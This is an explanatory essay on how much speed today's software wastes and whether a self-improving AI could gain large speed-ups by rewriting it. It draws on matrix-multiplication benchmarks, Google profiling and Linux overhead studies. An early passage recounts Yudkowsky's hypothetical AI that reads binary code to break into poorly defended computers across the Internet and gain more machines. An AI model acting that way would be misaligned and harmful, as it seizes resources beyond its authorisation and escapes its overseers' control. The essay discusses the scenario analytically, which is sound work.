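# How much slack is in today's software, and could an advanced AI gain large speed-ups by rewriting it?

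## What is the claim, and what does slack in software mean?

Computer programs rarely run directly on a processor. Several layers of other software, such as a language runtime, an operating system and device drivers, sit between a program and the chip, and each layer uses some of the machine's time. Programmers accept this because the layers save them work, such as writing a new disk driver for every application. AI systems also run on layered software. In discussions of self-improving AI, some people argue that existing software wastes most of the hardware's power and that people are bad at writing fast code. They conclude that a capable AI could rewrite everything down to the operating system and then run many times faster on the machines it already has.

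A tenfold speed-up from rewriting software would be about as useful as having ten times as many chips, and it would not require a new factory or data centre. But the published versions of the argument are narrower than the summary above, and they differ on where the speed-up would come from.

### Who has claimed what

The closest early statement of the claim comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who concluded in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) that people should not write software at all. He wanted "software synthesis" systems to do it. Such a system takes a precise specification of the problem, a probability distribution over the cases the code will handle, and a description of the hardware, and produces provably correct code with the shortest expected running time on that hardware. A self-improving system, in his sense, also has formal models of its own program,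 its programming language and the machine it runs on, and can change any part of itself.

That comes near the claim, since a machine would generate code specifically for each chip. But Omohundro's complaints about the software of 2007 concerned bugs, size and slow programmers. He cited a rocket lost to a number overflow, the 50 million lines of Windows Vista, and an estimate that a programmer on a large project produces about nine lines of working code a day. He did not estimate how much speed was lost. The one numerical result he offered was Marcus Hutter's 2002 theorem that there exists an algorithm that, on large enough inputs, runs within a factor of five of the fastest algorithm for any well-defined problem. Omohundro said the result is not directly practical, and it implies nothing about how far Windows or Python falls short of what the hardware can do.

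Most later writing on the subject goes back to a late-2008 blog debate between the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively.) Yudkowsky defines recursive self-improvement as an AI "rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", the methods by which it thinks. In his post "Hard Takeoff", an imagined AI reads the binary code of operating systems and routers to break into poorly defended computers across the Internet. It gains more machines this way, rather than faster software. Yudkowsky also compares a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex, which is a reason to expect better code from an AI, but he gives no estimate there of how much better.

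Where he does speak of wasted hardware, he means only that we have "incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking". In a comment he guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer of the day, maybe even one from 1996, but added that he had no real numbers to support the guess. His reason was that evolution designed the brain poorly and that neurons fire slowly. So the saving would come from a better design for a mind, not from faster versions of ordinary software such as file systems.

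Hanson's reply applies to low-level software, perhaps more than he intended. He imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can take over the world economy, and asked why anyone should believe its business plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the mouse and hypertext in the 1960s while pursuing the same kind of self-improvement. The team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Operating systems and compilers are very good examples of such tools. We can't tell from Engelbart's history whether an AI that can run many copies of itself would still need that community.

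In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described fast computers that nobody knows how to use for thinking as a kind of hardware overhang. Forum writers also speak of a computing overhang, in which installed machines could do far more than present methods get out of them, so a new method could bring a sudden jump. A favourite illustration is a production-planning benchmark that, according to a 2010 report by a council of advisers to the US president, became 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. This is strong evidence about algorithms, but it doesn't cover the operating system. *Foom & Doom 1* presents a more recent version of the overhang argument, which also depends on a future "compute-efficient kind of AI" with a simple core that nobody has yet discovered.

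Among low-level programs, compilers (which translate source code into the processor's instructions) get the closest attention, and Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both argue that a compiler optimising itself would soon stop improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, considers a program that optimises other programs for speed and is then run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. Yudkowsky had reached much the same view in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the 2008 debate, where he argued that a self-optimising compiler speeds itself up once, like an investor who buys a single bond and never reinvests. A faster compiler finishes sooner but still applies the same transformations, so it has little new to apply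 to itself. Yampolskiy argues that open-ended gains would need software that repeatedly replaces its original algorithm with a different approach.

The 20% figure deserves some suspicion, because Yampolskiy writes "perhaps by 20%" and names no compiler, program or machine. Three years later, *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) presents his illustration as a finding, citing him for the statement that compilers optimise their own code and gain around 20%.

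Turchin's draft also has the most direct sentence on low-level software in any of these texts. He writes that integrating microcode (the instructions inside a processor that carry out its machine code) with higher-level programming languages "provides a wide field for optimization". He doesn't estimate the size of this gain, although he does estimate gains of 2 to 5 times from faster serial processing and 100 to 1,000 times from specialised chips. He thinks optimising existing code is unlikely to bring exponential returns without radical changes. He places more hope in combining many modest improvements, over some thirty sublevels from hardware to goals, whose effects might multiply.

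Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) models the growth of machine intelligence as the effort applied to it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. The boldest estimate comes from a forum discussion around *Superintelligence 6*, a session of an online reading group on the book, where one participant estimated that optimising software frequently makes a program 1,000 times faster. Another factor of 1,000 from extra hardware would then give a new AI a millionfold gain within about two years.

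Asked where the figures came from, the participant described cases from working life. Combining database tables had cut a hopelessly slow query to a few seconds. A matrix program had become far faster once it used an algorithm suited to matrices that consist mostly of zeros. A macro had run one program over 1,000 files. The database and matrix cases changed the method or the layout of the data, while the macro mainly saved typing. None of the cases involved changing an operating system or a programming language. The participant did not guarantee the speed-up, and allowed that it might not exist if developers built the AI from parts they had been improving for years. Another member of the group raised a point that seems to me too obvious to skip: developers would have used up the easy gains on the way to human-level AI, because finding them does not require human-level AI.

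A commenter on a later forum post, *The AI explosion might never happen*, gave a similar estimate, putting the room for improvement in algorithms at "Several OOMs at least" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten).

### The layers under one request

Suppose someone types a question to a chatbot. The request passes through every layer of the software stack, the layers of software between a task and the hardware:

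- The operating system takes the incoming data from the network card and hands it to the right program. It also shares out memory and processor time among all the programs on the machine.
- The application is the server program that receives the question. It puts the request in a queue and cuts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model works.
- The framework, such as PyTorch, holds the model as a sequence of operations on large arrays of numbers and issues them in order.
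- The language runtime executes the parts of the application and framework that programmers wrote in a language such as Python.
- Libraries supply ready-made routines for the heavy operations, above all for multiplying matrices.
- The compiler has turned those routines into machine code for the particular chip, usually long before the question arrived.
- The driver passes commands from the main processor to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic.

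Each pass through the model produces one new token, so in the simplest setup the server repeats the middle of this sequence for every token of the answer.

The language runtime is the clearest example of how a layer slows a program. *Will AI replace software* (2025) shows the bytecode, an intermediate code, that Python produces from a short program for the Fibonacci numbers. One line of the program adds the last two numbers of a list and appends the sum. Python translates that line into eleven bytecode instructions, only one of which is the addition. Another program, the Python virtual machine, then reads the instructions one by one and carries out each with its own machine code, because the processor does not run bytecode directly.

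In a chatbot, Python mostly sends instructions to the graphics processor, and it can often prepare the next operation while the current one is still running. Python's slowness adds no delay until the graphics processor has to wait, so a chatbot does not necessarily waste ten elevenths of its time.

The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings here. An operating-system kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs on the main processor and controls memory, processes and devices. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. An AI that speeds up a GPU kernel does not change the operating system.

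### Slack, baseline and bound

Slack is the factor by which a program could run faster, or use less hardware, on the same machine with the same result. To measure it one needs a bound, the best that the hardware or mathematics allows. To measure an improvement one needs a baseline, the existing program that the new one replaces:

speed-up = baseline time ÷ new time

slack = present time ÷ time at the bound

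If a program takes 60 seconds on a machine that could do the job in 6, its slack is 10. A rewrite that takes 20 seconds is a threefold speed-up over that baseline and leaves a slack of about 3.3. The size of a speed-up depends on the baseline, so it doesn't show how much slack is left. A thousandfold speed-up over a first draft may only match a library that anyone could have downloaded, while a 5% gain over a well-tuned library may remove nearly all the slack that remained.

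A bound on speed also has to be defined carefully, because the best possible running time depends on how much memory the program may use. Omohundro drew such a bound as a curve, with program size on one axis and average running time on the other. No program can exist below the curve. A larger program can usually be faster because it can store answers it would otherwise have to compute, and at the extreme it becomes one huge lookup table. Engineers can work out a limit for a fixed computation from the chip's data sheet. But when many different methods might solve a task, mathematicians usually cannot prove how little computation would do, so an estimate of the total slack is a guess about methods nobody has found.

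Slack in one layer is also a poor guide to the whole. The formula that connects them goes back to the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If an AI makes the code that takes up 90% of a program's running time 1,000 times faster, the whole program becomes 9.9 times faster, because the code that took the other 10% now takes up nearly all the time. If the operating system's work accounts for 5% of the running time, removing that work makes the program 1.05 times faster.

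Amdahl's law also limits Turchin's idea that gains at different levels multiply. A chip that is twice as fast, running an algorithm with half as many steps, does finish in a quarter of the time. But gains don't multiply when they apply to separate parts of the running time. Suppose the language runtime takes 50% of the time, the operating system 10%, and everything else 40% (invented figures). Making both the runtime and the operating system ten times faster speeds up the program about 2.2 times, not the 100 times you would get by multiplying the two gains.

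### Three gains that look alike

An AI developer can get more out of the same chips in three ways. The first is implementation efficiency, where the program performs the same arithmetic and returns the same answer, but the processor spends less time idle or on overhead. The second is algorithmic progress, where the program reaches the same result by a different method that needs less computation, such as skipping the zeros in a matrix. The third is training a better model, which gives better answers for the same computing time.

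The claim about rewriting operating systems, languages and libraries concerns implementation efficiency, but most of the large numbers in its history come from other kinds of improvement. The factor of 43,000 in production planning came from better algorithms, as apparently did the best cases behind the forum's factor of 1,000. Yudkowsky's desktop mind would be a new kind of AI. The distinction is especially sharp for language models, because their program code is small and most of their ability is in the learned weights, billions of numbers that a faster operating system would not change. It also matters for whether improvements would lead to further improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* treats this as plausible for software progress as a whole, while Cannell disputes Yudkowsky's version of it in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

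Some speed-ups are borderline cases. For example, engineers often store a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model faster but changes its answers slightly. Strictly, this fails the "same result" test, so a speed-up that depends on it should come with a measurement of how much the answers changed.

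## How far are ordinary programs from what their hardware can do?

The best-known example of slack in ordinary software is a program that multiplies two large matrices. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) uses it to argue that computers will increasingly have to get faster through better software, algorithms and chip design, because transistors cannot shrink much further. The first version is a few lines of Python and runs for six hours. The last does the same job on the same machine in under half a second. In an interview with MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Leiserson put the overall speed-up at roughly 60,000 times. His MIT lectures give slightly different timings and a factor of about 53,000, and the step-by-step account below uses the lecture figures.

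### From six hours to 0.39 seconds

Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, starts with the task of multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products, so the task takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions in total. The machine was a rented Amazon server with two nine-core Intel processors running at 2.9 billion clock cycles a second. Each core can do at most 16 of these operations per cycle, so the server's peak is roughly 836 billion operations a second.

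The Python version consists of three nested loops. It took 21,042 seconds and reached less than a thousandth of one per cent of that peak. Leiserson then improved the program one step at a time:

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Times faster than the row above | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.00075% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| C, loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
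| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7 | 9.2% |
| Recursive splitting | 1.30 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

Python interprets its bytecode one instruction at a time, so each multiplication and its accompanying addition took about 890 clock cycles. Java also starts by interpreting, but its runtime counts how often each piece of code runs and translates the pieces that run often into machine code while the program is running. A C compiler translates the whole program before it runs.

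The next gain came from changing how the program read memory. A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks of 64 bytes, each holding eight neighbouring numbers, and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. The original loops went down the columns of the second matrix, although the program stored that matrix row by row. Consecutive reads were therefore 4,096 numbers apart, and the processor fetched eight numbers to use one. Swapping the two inner loops made the program read along the rows without changing the answer. The slowest loop order took 3,057 seconds, longer than the Java version.

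Until then the compiler had translated the C code with its optimisations turned off. Turning them on takes one extra command-line option, and it made the program more than three times faster.

The program was still using only one core. Splitting the outermost loop among all 18 cores made it almost 18 times faster, though Leiserson warns that most code is harder to divide. Splitting the innermost loop instead made the program take 532 seconds, about ten times longer than on a single core, because each core received tiny jobs and handing them out took much longer than the arithmetic.

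Tiling means working on small square blocks of the matrices. To compute one row of the answer, which is 4,096 numbers, the program has to read the entire second matrix, which takes about 16.8 million memory accesses. Computing a 64-by-64 block of the answer also produces 4,096 numbers, but it uses only 64 rows of one matrix and 64 columns of the other, which takes about 528,000 accesses. Tiling reduced the number of times the program had to go all the way to main memory from 8.6 billion to 416 million.

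A processor has several caches of different sizes, though, and one block size cannot suit them all. The recursive version splits the matrices into quarters and keeps splitting them, so that at some stage the pieces fit each cache. Leiserson's first attempt split the matrices down to single numbers and took 94 seconds, because the program spent its time calling functions. Stopping at blocks of 32 by 32, a size he found by trying several, brought the time down to 1.30 seconds.

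The last two steps rely on vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. Compilers avoid the newest of these by default because the program may have to run on an older chip. Leiserson told the compiler which chip to target and let it reorder floating-point arithmetic, which can change the last digits of the answer. For the final version, he wrote the vector instructions by hand, rearranged the data to suit them, and tested many variants.

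### A factor of 53,000, or of 2.4

Leiserson puts the total speed-up at a factor of 53,292. Replacing Python with C contributes a factor of only 18, running on all 18 cores contributes another 18, and better use of the caches, the compiler and the vector instructions contributes the remaining factor of about 160. A company that already runs a separate job on every core would gain nothing from spreading each job across all of them, so its total speed-up would be nearer 3,000.

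Against the bound the numbers are much smaller. The final version ran at about 42% of the server's peak, so its slack is at most 2.4. The true figure is probably lower, because no real program can keep every core calculating in every cycle. (The arithmetic rate is the right bound here because each number takes part in 4,096 products. In programs that reuse their data less, memory speed sets the limit, and the roofline model covers both cases.)

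The bound also assumes the schoolbook method. To multiply two matrices by splitting each into quarters, the schoolbook method needs eight smaller multiplications, while Volker Strassen's method needs seven. A program using Strassen's method could in principle finish sooner than the peak rate seems to allow, but that would be algorithmic progress rather than a better implementation of the same arithmetic.

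Intel had already solved this problem years earlier. Its Math Kernel Library did the multiplication in 0.41 seconds, so anyone who called it would have had nearly the whole factor of 53,000 without any of the work above. The six-hour baseline therefore mostly measures how much slower a program runs without that library. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, later found that the first call in a program is slower than the ones that follow, and that repeated calls took about 0.30 seconds. That is roughly 55% of peak, which leaves a slack of at most 1.8.

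### Why numerical Python is not slow

People who do numerical work in Python rarely write such loops. They use NumPy, a library that stores an array as one block of raw binary numbers and passes it to compiled routines. Python interprets a single call and the compiled code does the billions of steps, so the interpreter adds overhead once per call instead of once per number.

*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a forum essay, reports a quick test of multiplying two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Three nested loops in Python took 130 to 140 seconds, while a single NumPy call took about 40 milliseconds, more than 3,000 times faster. The gain comes partly from compiled code and partly from how NumPy organises the calculation.

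The plain Python version stays slow even with a better algorithm. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports that NumPy's routine was orders of magnitude faster than a textbook Python implementation of Strassen's method, even though Strassen's method needs fewer multiplications. The interpreter's overhead was much larger than the arithmetic saved.

AI programs also use Python mainly to call compiled code, so translating their Python into C would not make their matrix multiplications 18 times faster, let alone 53,000 times.

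### How much does the language cost?

In the table, Java is 8.8 times faster than Python. Algorithmica's *Programming Languages* compares the same triple loop on a different machine and finds a factor of 63. The factors differ mostly because Java needed about 100 clock cycles per multiplication in Leiserson's test and only about 13 in Algorithmica's, while Python needed roughly 800 to 900 in both. Leiserson's matrices were probably too large for the caches, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for memory.

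The same effect makes C look worse than it should in Leiserson's table. His first C program needed about 49 cycles per multiplication, but only about 2.3 after he reordered the loops and turned on the compiler's optimisations. Python was 18 times slower than the careless C program and 385 times slower than the sensible one. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a blog post from PyPy, the project behind an alternative Python runtime, also remarks that the step from Python to C looked smaller than expected. But it calls the problem one that Python is "completely unsuited for", so any comparison based on it will exaggerate the gap between the languages.

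The same Python program can run at very different speeds depending on the runtime. In Programming Language Benchmarks' *Nim VS Python benchmarks*, a Python file took 710 milliseconds under CPython, the standard runtime, and 94 under PyPy, which compiles frequently used code while the program runs. A version in Nim, a compiled language, took 72. The runtime therefore accounted for most of the 710 milliseconds. On another task in the same collection, the PyPy run finished in about 1.2 seconds, while the Nim programs hit the time limit, which shows how much a ranking of languages depends on the task and on who wrote the programs.

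A mailing-list exchange shows a similar problem with baselines. A member reported that inverting a 500 by 500 matrix as part of an encryption scheme took 223 seconds in Python, 29.6 in PHP, 4.3 in Java, 2.5 in C and 1.7 in Rust. Levine (2025), in *Perl (was Re: forth on early unix)*, objected that anyone doing numerical work in Python would use NumPy and SciPy, and suspected that the same simple code had been mechanically translated into each language. The objection is reasonable, but the matrix held elements of a finite field, where all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. NumPy's standard inversion routine does not handle that, although NumPy could still do the row operations. A slow language runtime slows programs most when they do unusual calculations that have no ready-made routine.

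In the most widely quoted comparison of programming languages, *Energy Efficiency across Programming Languages* (2017), Pereira and colleagues measured the energy use of 27 languages on a public collection of small benchmark programs. C was among the most efficient and Python among the least, and people have since cited the ranking as a reason to give up Python. In 2024, van Kempen, Berger and colleagues argued in *It's Not Easy Being Green* that the ranking confuses languages with their implementations and with the particular benchmark programs, some of which use several cores while others use one. Once they accounted for such differences, energy use largely followed running time. On their account, a faster runtime or a better program saves energy because it finishes sooner, and the choice of language has little or no separate effect.

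### Is matrix multiplication typical?

Leiserson tells his students that they won't generally see improvements of this size. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a later version of the same lecture, Chen (2025) calls matrix multiplication "an exception" because other programs have less headroom, start from a better baseline, and have a less direct route to a faster version. According to the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, gains from software and the other upper layers will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

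Matrix multiplication is a very favourable case for optimisation because the numbers needed at each step are predictable, every part of the answer can be calculated independently, and each number is used thousands of times. A program that follows links through a database has none of these advantages. Each step depends on what the last one found, so extra cores and vector instructions do little to speed it up.

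Computer Enhance's *Python Revisited*, part of a programming course, instead describes speed-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 times as typical. Its evidence is a loop that adds up a list of numbers. The Python version performed 0.006 additions per clock cycle and the final version 52, a factor of more than 8,000. This confirms that such large factors are not limited to matrices. But adding up a list is just as regular a task, and the baseline is again interpreted Python, so the result is weak evidence about more complicated programs.

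Starting from C is a fairer test because it removes the interpreter from the comparison. Satish and colleagues at Intel did this in *Can Traditional Programming Bridge the Ninja Performance Gap for Parallel Computing Applications?* (2012). They defined the "Ninja gap" as the difference in speed between simply written C or C++ that ignores parallel hardware and the best code that experts can produce for the same chip. They found a large gap across a set of calculation-heavy benchmarks, then closed most of it by making well-known changes to the algorithms and data layout and using a modern compiler. In Leiserson's example the corresponding gap is a factor of about 140, from 54.6 seconds for the optimised single-core C program to 0.39 for the hand-written version. There too, the compiler produced most of the speed-up once the program had a suitable structure, and writing the vector instructions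 by hand added only a factor of 1.8.

That result did not hold on newer hardware. In 2023 Schardl ran the recursive version on an Amazon server with 48 cores and wider vector instructions, whose peak is about 5.5 times higher than that of the older server. The program took 1.09 seconds, only 1.2 times faster than on the older server, so its slack grew from about 8 to about 37. Letting the compiler use the widest vector instructions cut the time to 0.82 seconds, or 3.6% of peak. A hand-written version took 0.052 seconds, almost 16 times faster than the compiler's best, and reached 58% of peak.

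The compiler did badly because it kept the original order of the calculation. Every few multiplications, its code loaded part of the answer from the cache, updated it and stored it again. Schardl instead kept a small block of the answer in the processor's registers, the few storage places next to its arithmetic units, until that block was complete. In a simplified example with 16 results, this cut the number of loads and stores from 208 to 88. He then found a version with half as many loads, but it was slower, at 0.063 seconds, because the instructions that replaced the loads had to share one of the chip's execution units with the arithmetic. Such results are hard to predict from the source code, so performance engineers spend much of their time running experiments.

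Schardl's code also beat Intel's library, which took 0.061 seconds on all 48 cores. On the 24 cores of one processor, the library was faster, taking 0.082 seconds to Schardl's 0.092. The library took nearly twice as long with one method of dividing work among the cores as with another. A capable AI might find such gains by trial and error, but in well-tuned routines they are tens of per cent or perhaps a factor of two, and they may vanish on a different machine.

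Programs that spread their work over many machines can waste much more. *Scalability! But at What COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) examines published systems for analysing large networks, such as the links between web pages. The systems' developers had shown that they ran faster with more cores. McSherry, Isard and Murray timed them against simple programs they wrote to do the same tasks on a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions on one core. Some of the systems needed hundreds of cores to beat the single thread, and others never beat it in any configuration their developers had reported.

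A system can scale well and still be slow if most of the work it divides among machines is its own overhead. Leiserson's mistake with the innermost loop, which made 18 cores take ten times longer than one, is a smaller example. Slack in the implementation doesn't explain the whole difference between the clusters and the single thread, because for some tasks McSherry and his colleagues also used a better algorithm that was awkward to express in the cluster systems' programming model. A single machine is also not enough when the data don't fit on it or when the work has to continue after a machine fails.

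### Wirth's law and everyday software

People were complaining that software wastes better hardware before any of these measurements were made. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth wrote that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. This is now called Wirth's law, although he credited it to a colleague, Martin Reiser. Wirth blamed programs that accumulate features few users need, and he offered Oberon, a compact operating system and language he built with Jürg Gutknecht, as proof that software could do without them.

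Programmers of that period had little reason to listen, because a slow program became faster every time its owner bought a new computer. In Chen's comparison of similarly priced Apple computers, the Apple II of 1977 cost $1,395 and ran at 1 million cycles a second with 48 kilobytes of memory, while a Power Macintosh of 2004 cost $1,499 and ran at 1.8 billion cycles a second with 256 megabytes. After 2004 clock speeds levelled off, and chip makers added cores and vector instructions, which speed up only programs that use them. Wirth's law therefore has a second cause, which Wirth did not have in mind. A program can now fall further behind its hardware without gaining any features, as Schardl's recursive version did.

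John Carmack, the programmer of the games *Doom* and *Quake*, made the optimistic version of Wirth's argument in a 2025 post on X. He thought that more of the world than many people imagine could run on outdated hardware if optimisation were truly a priority. He suggested, for example, rebuilding products made of many small interpreted services as single programs in compiled languages. This is close to the claim that an advanced AI could gain large speed-ups by rewriting software, and Carmack has unusual experience of writing fast code. But he was responding to a thought experiment about a world without new chips, and he gave no measurements.

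The available measurements come mostly from short loops, which are easy to time and easy to improve. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* has one example from an ordinary business product, a recommendation program that took about a second to answer each request. After its programmer rewrote it in C, it took less than 10 milliseconds, a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. The program used a method whose running time grows exponentially with the amount of data, but it only ever had a handful of data points, so the implementation was the main thing to fix. The programmer also chose to tell this story because the rewrite worked. To estimate the slack in everyday software, someone would have to pick programs without knowing how much they would improve, rewrite them, and report all the results, including those for programs that hardly improved.

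## How much time does the operating system cost, and what happens when it is removed?

Leiserson's matrix program hardly uses the operating system. It allocates memory for its matrices, starts one thread per core, and then does arithmetic until it finishes, so a faster Linux would not have sped it up noticeably. A database or web server uses the operating system every time it receives a request, reads a file or sends a reply, so a faster operating system could speed it up noticeably.

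### What the operating system does with its time

An operating system has to prevent programs from reading each other's memory or overwriting each other's files. To support this, processors run ordinary programs in a restricted mode, and only the operating-system kernel runs in the privileged mode that gives control of memory and devices. To read a file, a program makes a system call by executing an instruction that switches the processor to the privileged mode and jumps to a fixed point in the kernel's code. The kernel checks the request, carries it out and returns to the program.

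The switch itself can be cheap. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux’s Core Operations*, found that entering and leaving Linux took fewer than 100 clock cycles without recent security patches, or about 0.04 microseconds on their server. Other work usually costs more:

- The operating-system kernel often copies data between its own memory and the program's. A program that reads a file in the usual way gets a second copy of data that the operating system has already loaded.
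- Page tables record where each part of a program's memory is physically stored, normally in pages of 4 kilobytes. The processor keeps recently used entries in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), and has to search the page tables when an entry is missing. If the page tables have no entry for the page either, the operating system has to create one.
- A context switch replaces the thread running on a core with another one. The operating system saves the first thread's registers and loads the second's, and the new thread may find little of its own data in the caches.
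- Network cards and disks interrupt the processor when they have finished an operation. The core then stops what it was doing and runs the driver's code.

Security patches have made several of these operations slower. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let an ordinary program read the operating-system kernel's memory. The processor could start a forbidden read before it had finished checking the program's permission. It then cancelled the read, but the value left traces in the cache, and an attacker could recover the value by timing later reads.

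Linux now hides nearly all of the kernel's memory while an ordinary program is running. It does this by switching page tables on every entry to and exit from the kernel, which raised the minimum time to enter and leave from under 100 cycles to between 400 and 500. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the change made core operations 22% slower on average and short file reads about 60% slower. Newer processors label entries in the TLB, their cache of address translations, by page table, so Linux does not have to empty it at each switch. Without this feature, the shortest read would have taken more than twice as long as it did before the change.

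### How large is the share?

The best-known figures for a large company's servers come from Google. They appear in *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers* (Kanev, 2016), a doctoral thesis that includes a study Kanev and his colleagues published in 2015. He used a profiler that picks machines at random and records which function is running at random moments. Google's programs spent almost a fifth of their processor time in the operating-system kernel. The scheduler, the part that decides which thread runs next, took more than 5% of all processor time even after Google had tuned it extensively. It has many threads to manage, since the busiest tenth of the machines each had about 4,500 or more.

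If Google could remove the operating-system kernel and nothing had to take over its work, the same programs would run at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law, where 0.2 is the kernel's share of running time. A real replacement would gain less, because other code would still have to deliver network packets and divide the cores among programs.

The "datacenter tax", a term from Kanev's thesis, is library code that takes another 22 to 27% of processor time. People sometimes confuse it with the operating system's share. This code converts data to and from Google's standard message format, calls programs on other machines, compresses and hashes data, and allocates and copies memory. Compression alone accounts for about a quarter of the tax. Removing both the tax and the operating-system kernel would give a speed-up of at most 1.7 to 1.9 times, but a service that runs on thousands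 of machines still has to send messages between them.

Kanev profiled only C++ because Google's Java, Python and Go programs, although they make up a lot of code, used a small share of the processor time. Google therefore could not have saved much overall by replacing slow languages. Processor time was also spread across many programs, with the busiest using about 10% and the top 50 together using about 60%. In one search program, 353 functions accounted for 80% of the time, and the busiest took only 6.3%. Kanev remarks that the gain from tuning such a program does not always justify the engineers' time. An AI that could do the work cheaply would make tuning worthwhile more often, but it would have to improve hundreds of functions to get a large result.

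Sriraman and Dhanotia (2020) found in *Accelerometer* that some of Facebook's services spent even less of their time on the application's own logic, as little as 18% of processor cycles. The rest went to supporting work such as input and output, logging and compression. Much of that work runs in libraries rather than in the operating system, so Linux accounts for only part of the remaining 82%.

Ren and colleagues measured individual programs. The right-hand column below applies Amdahl's law to their figures:

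| Program and task | Share of time in the operating-system kernel | Speed-up if that share disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Spark (data analysis), small example | 3% | 1.03 |
| Compiling Linux | 7% | 1.08 |
| PostgreSQL (database), standard benchmark | 17% | 1.20 |
| Chromium (browser), a video and a news article | 29% | 1.41 |
| Redis (in-memory data store), 100,000 requests | 41% | 1.69 |

Redis is at the bottom because it does little work of its own. It keeps its data in memory, and looking up a value takes far less time than receiving the request and sending the reply.

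A calculation with invented figures shows why such services are sensitive to operating-system overhead. Suppose a core runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second and answers 200,000 requests a second, which leaves 12,000 cycles for each request. Receiving and answering a request takes at least two system calls. If entering and leaving the kernel takes 500 cycles per call, two calls use about 8% of the core's time, not counting the time Linux spends processing packets. By contrast, a program that calculates for a full second between system calls loses only 500 cycles out of 2.4 billion.

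How the operating system handles idle cores can also slow responses or waste power, which shares of processor time don't measure. The operating system can put an idle core into a light or deep sleep, and deeper sleep saves more power but the core takes longer to wake. On some of the Google workloads that Kanev tested, a poor choice of sleep state increased response time or power use by up to 10%.

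### How much slack is inside Linux?

Linux has also become slower at many basic operations. Ren and colleagues used the same server to time operations such as reading a file, starting a process and receiving a message on Linux versions released over seven years. Three quarters of the operations were slower in the newest version than in the oldest, many by half or more.

They traced most of the slowdowns to eleven changes: four security measures, four new features and three configuration problems. One mistaken setting turned on unnecessary time accounting at every entry to and exit from the operating system. It slowed the tests by 50% on average and stayed in place for more than eleven months, across five successive versions. A feature that tracks the memory use of groups of programs was not optimised for six and a half years.

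A small code change can recover most of the speed lost to a security patch. Programs use the select operation to find out which of their network connections have data waiting. In Ren and colleagues' test, select made 31 indirect calls, in which the processor looks up the address of the next function while the program is running. A patch against Spectre, a flaw related to Meltdown, added 30 to 35 cycles to each call and made the operation 68% slower. Ren and colleagues added a few lines that check for the most common types of connection and call the right function directly. This reduced the slowdown to 5.7% and kept the protection.

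Disabling all eleven changes made Redis up to 56% faster, and the web servers Apache and Nginx up to 33% and 34% faster. Eight of the changes could be disabled through configuration and the other three with a simple patch. But the faster system lacked several protections, so it was no longer doing quite the same job. An organisation might accept that on a machine that runs only its own trusted code, but a company that rents servers to strangers could not.

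Finding the right settings takes a lot of work. *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019), a summary of the study on the computer science blog The Morning Paper, describes this effort as perhaps the study's most interesting lesson. Red Hat and Suse, which sell versions of Linux to businesses, normally needed 6 to 18 months to tune a new version before releasing it. Google had more than 100 engineers on similar work. Much of the work is measuring, changing a setting and measuring again, which a capable AI might do faster. But the AI would have to improve on those tuned versions, and most of the mistakes that Ren and colleagues describe are already fixed.

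### Going around the operating system

Researchers have achieved larger gains with kernel bypass, in which a program uses a network card or storage device directly, without going through the operating-system kernel for each operation.

*Arrakis* (Peter et al., 2014) divides the operating system's work in two. The kernel still decides which programs may use a device and sets up their access. Each program then exchanges data directly with its own virtual copy of the device, and the hardware enforces the limits. In a test of Redis while it was saving its data to storage, response times fell by a factor of 2 to 5 compared with a well-tuned Linux, and writes per second rose ninefold.

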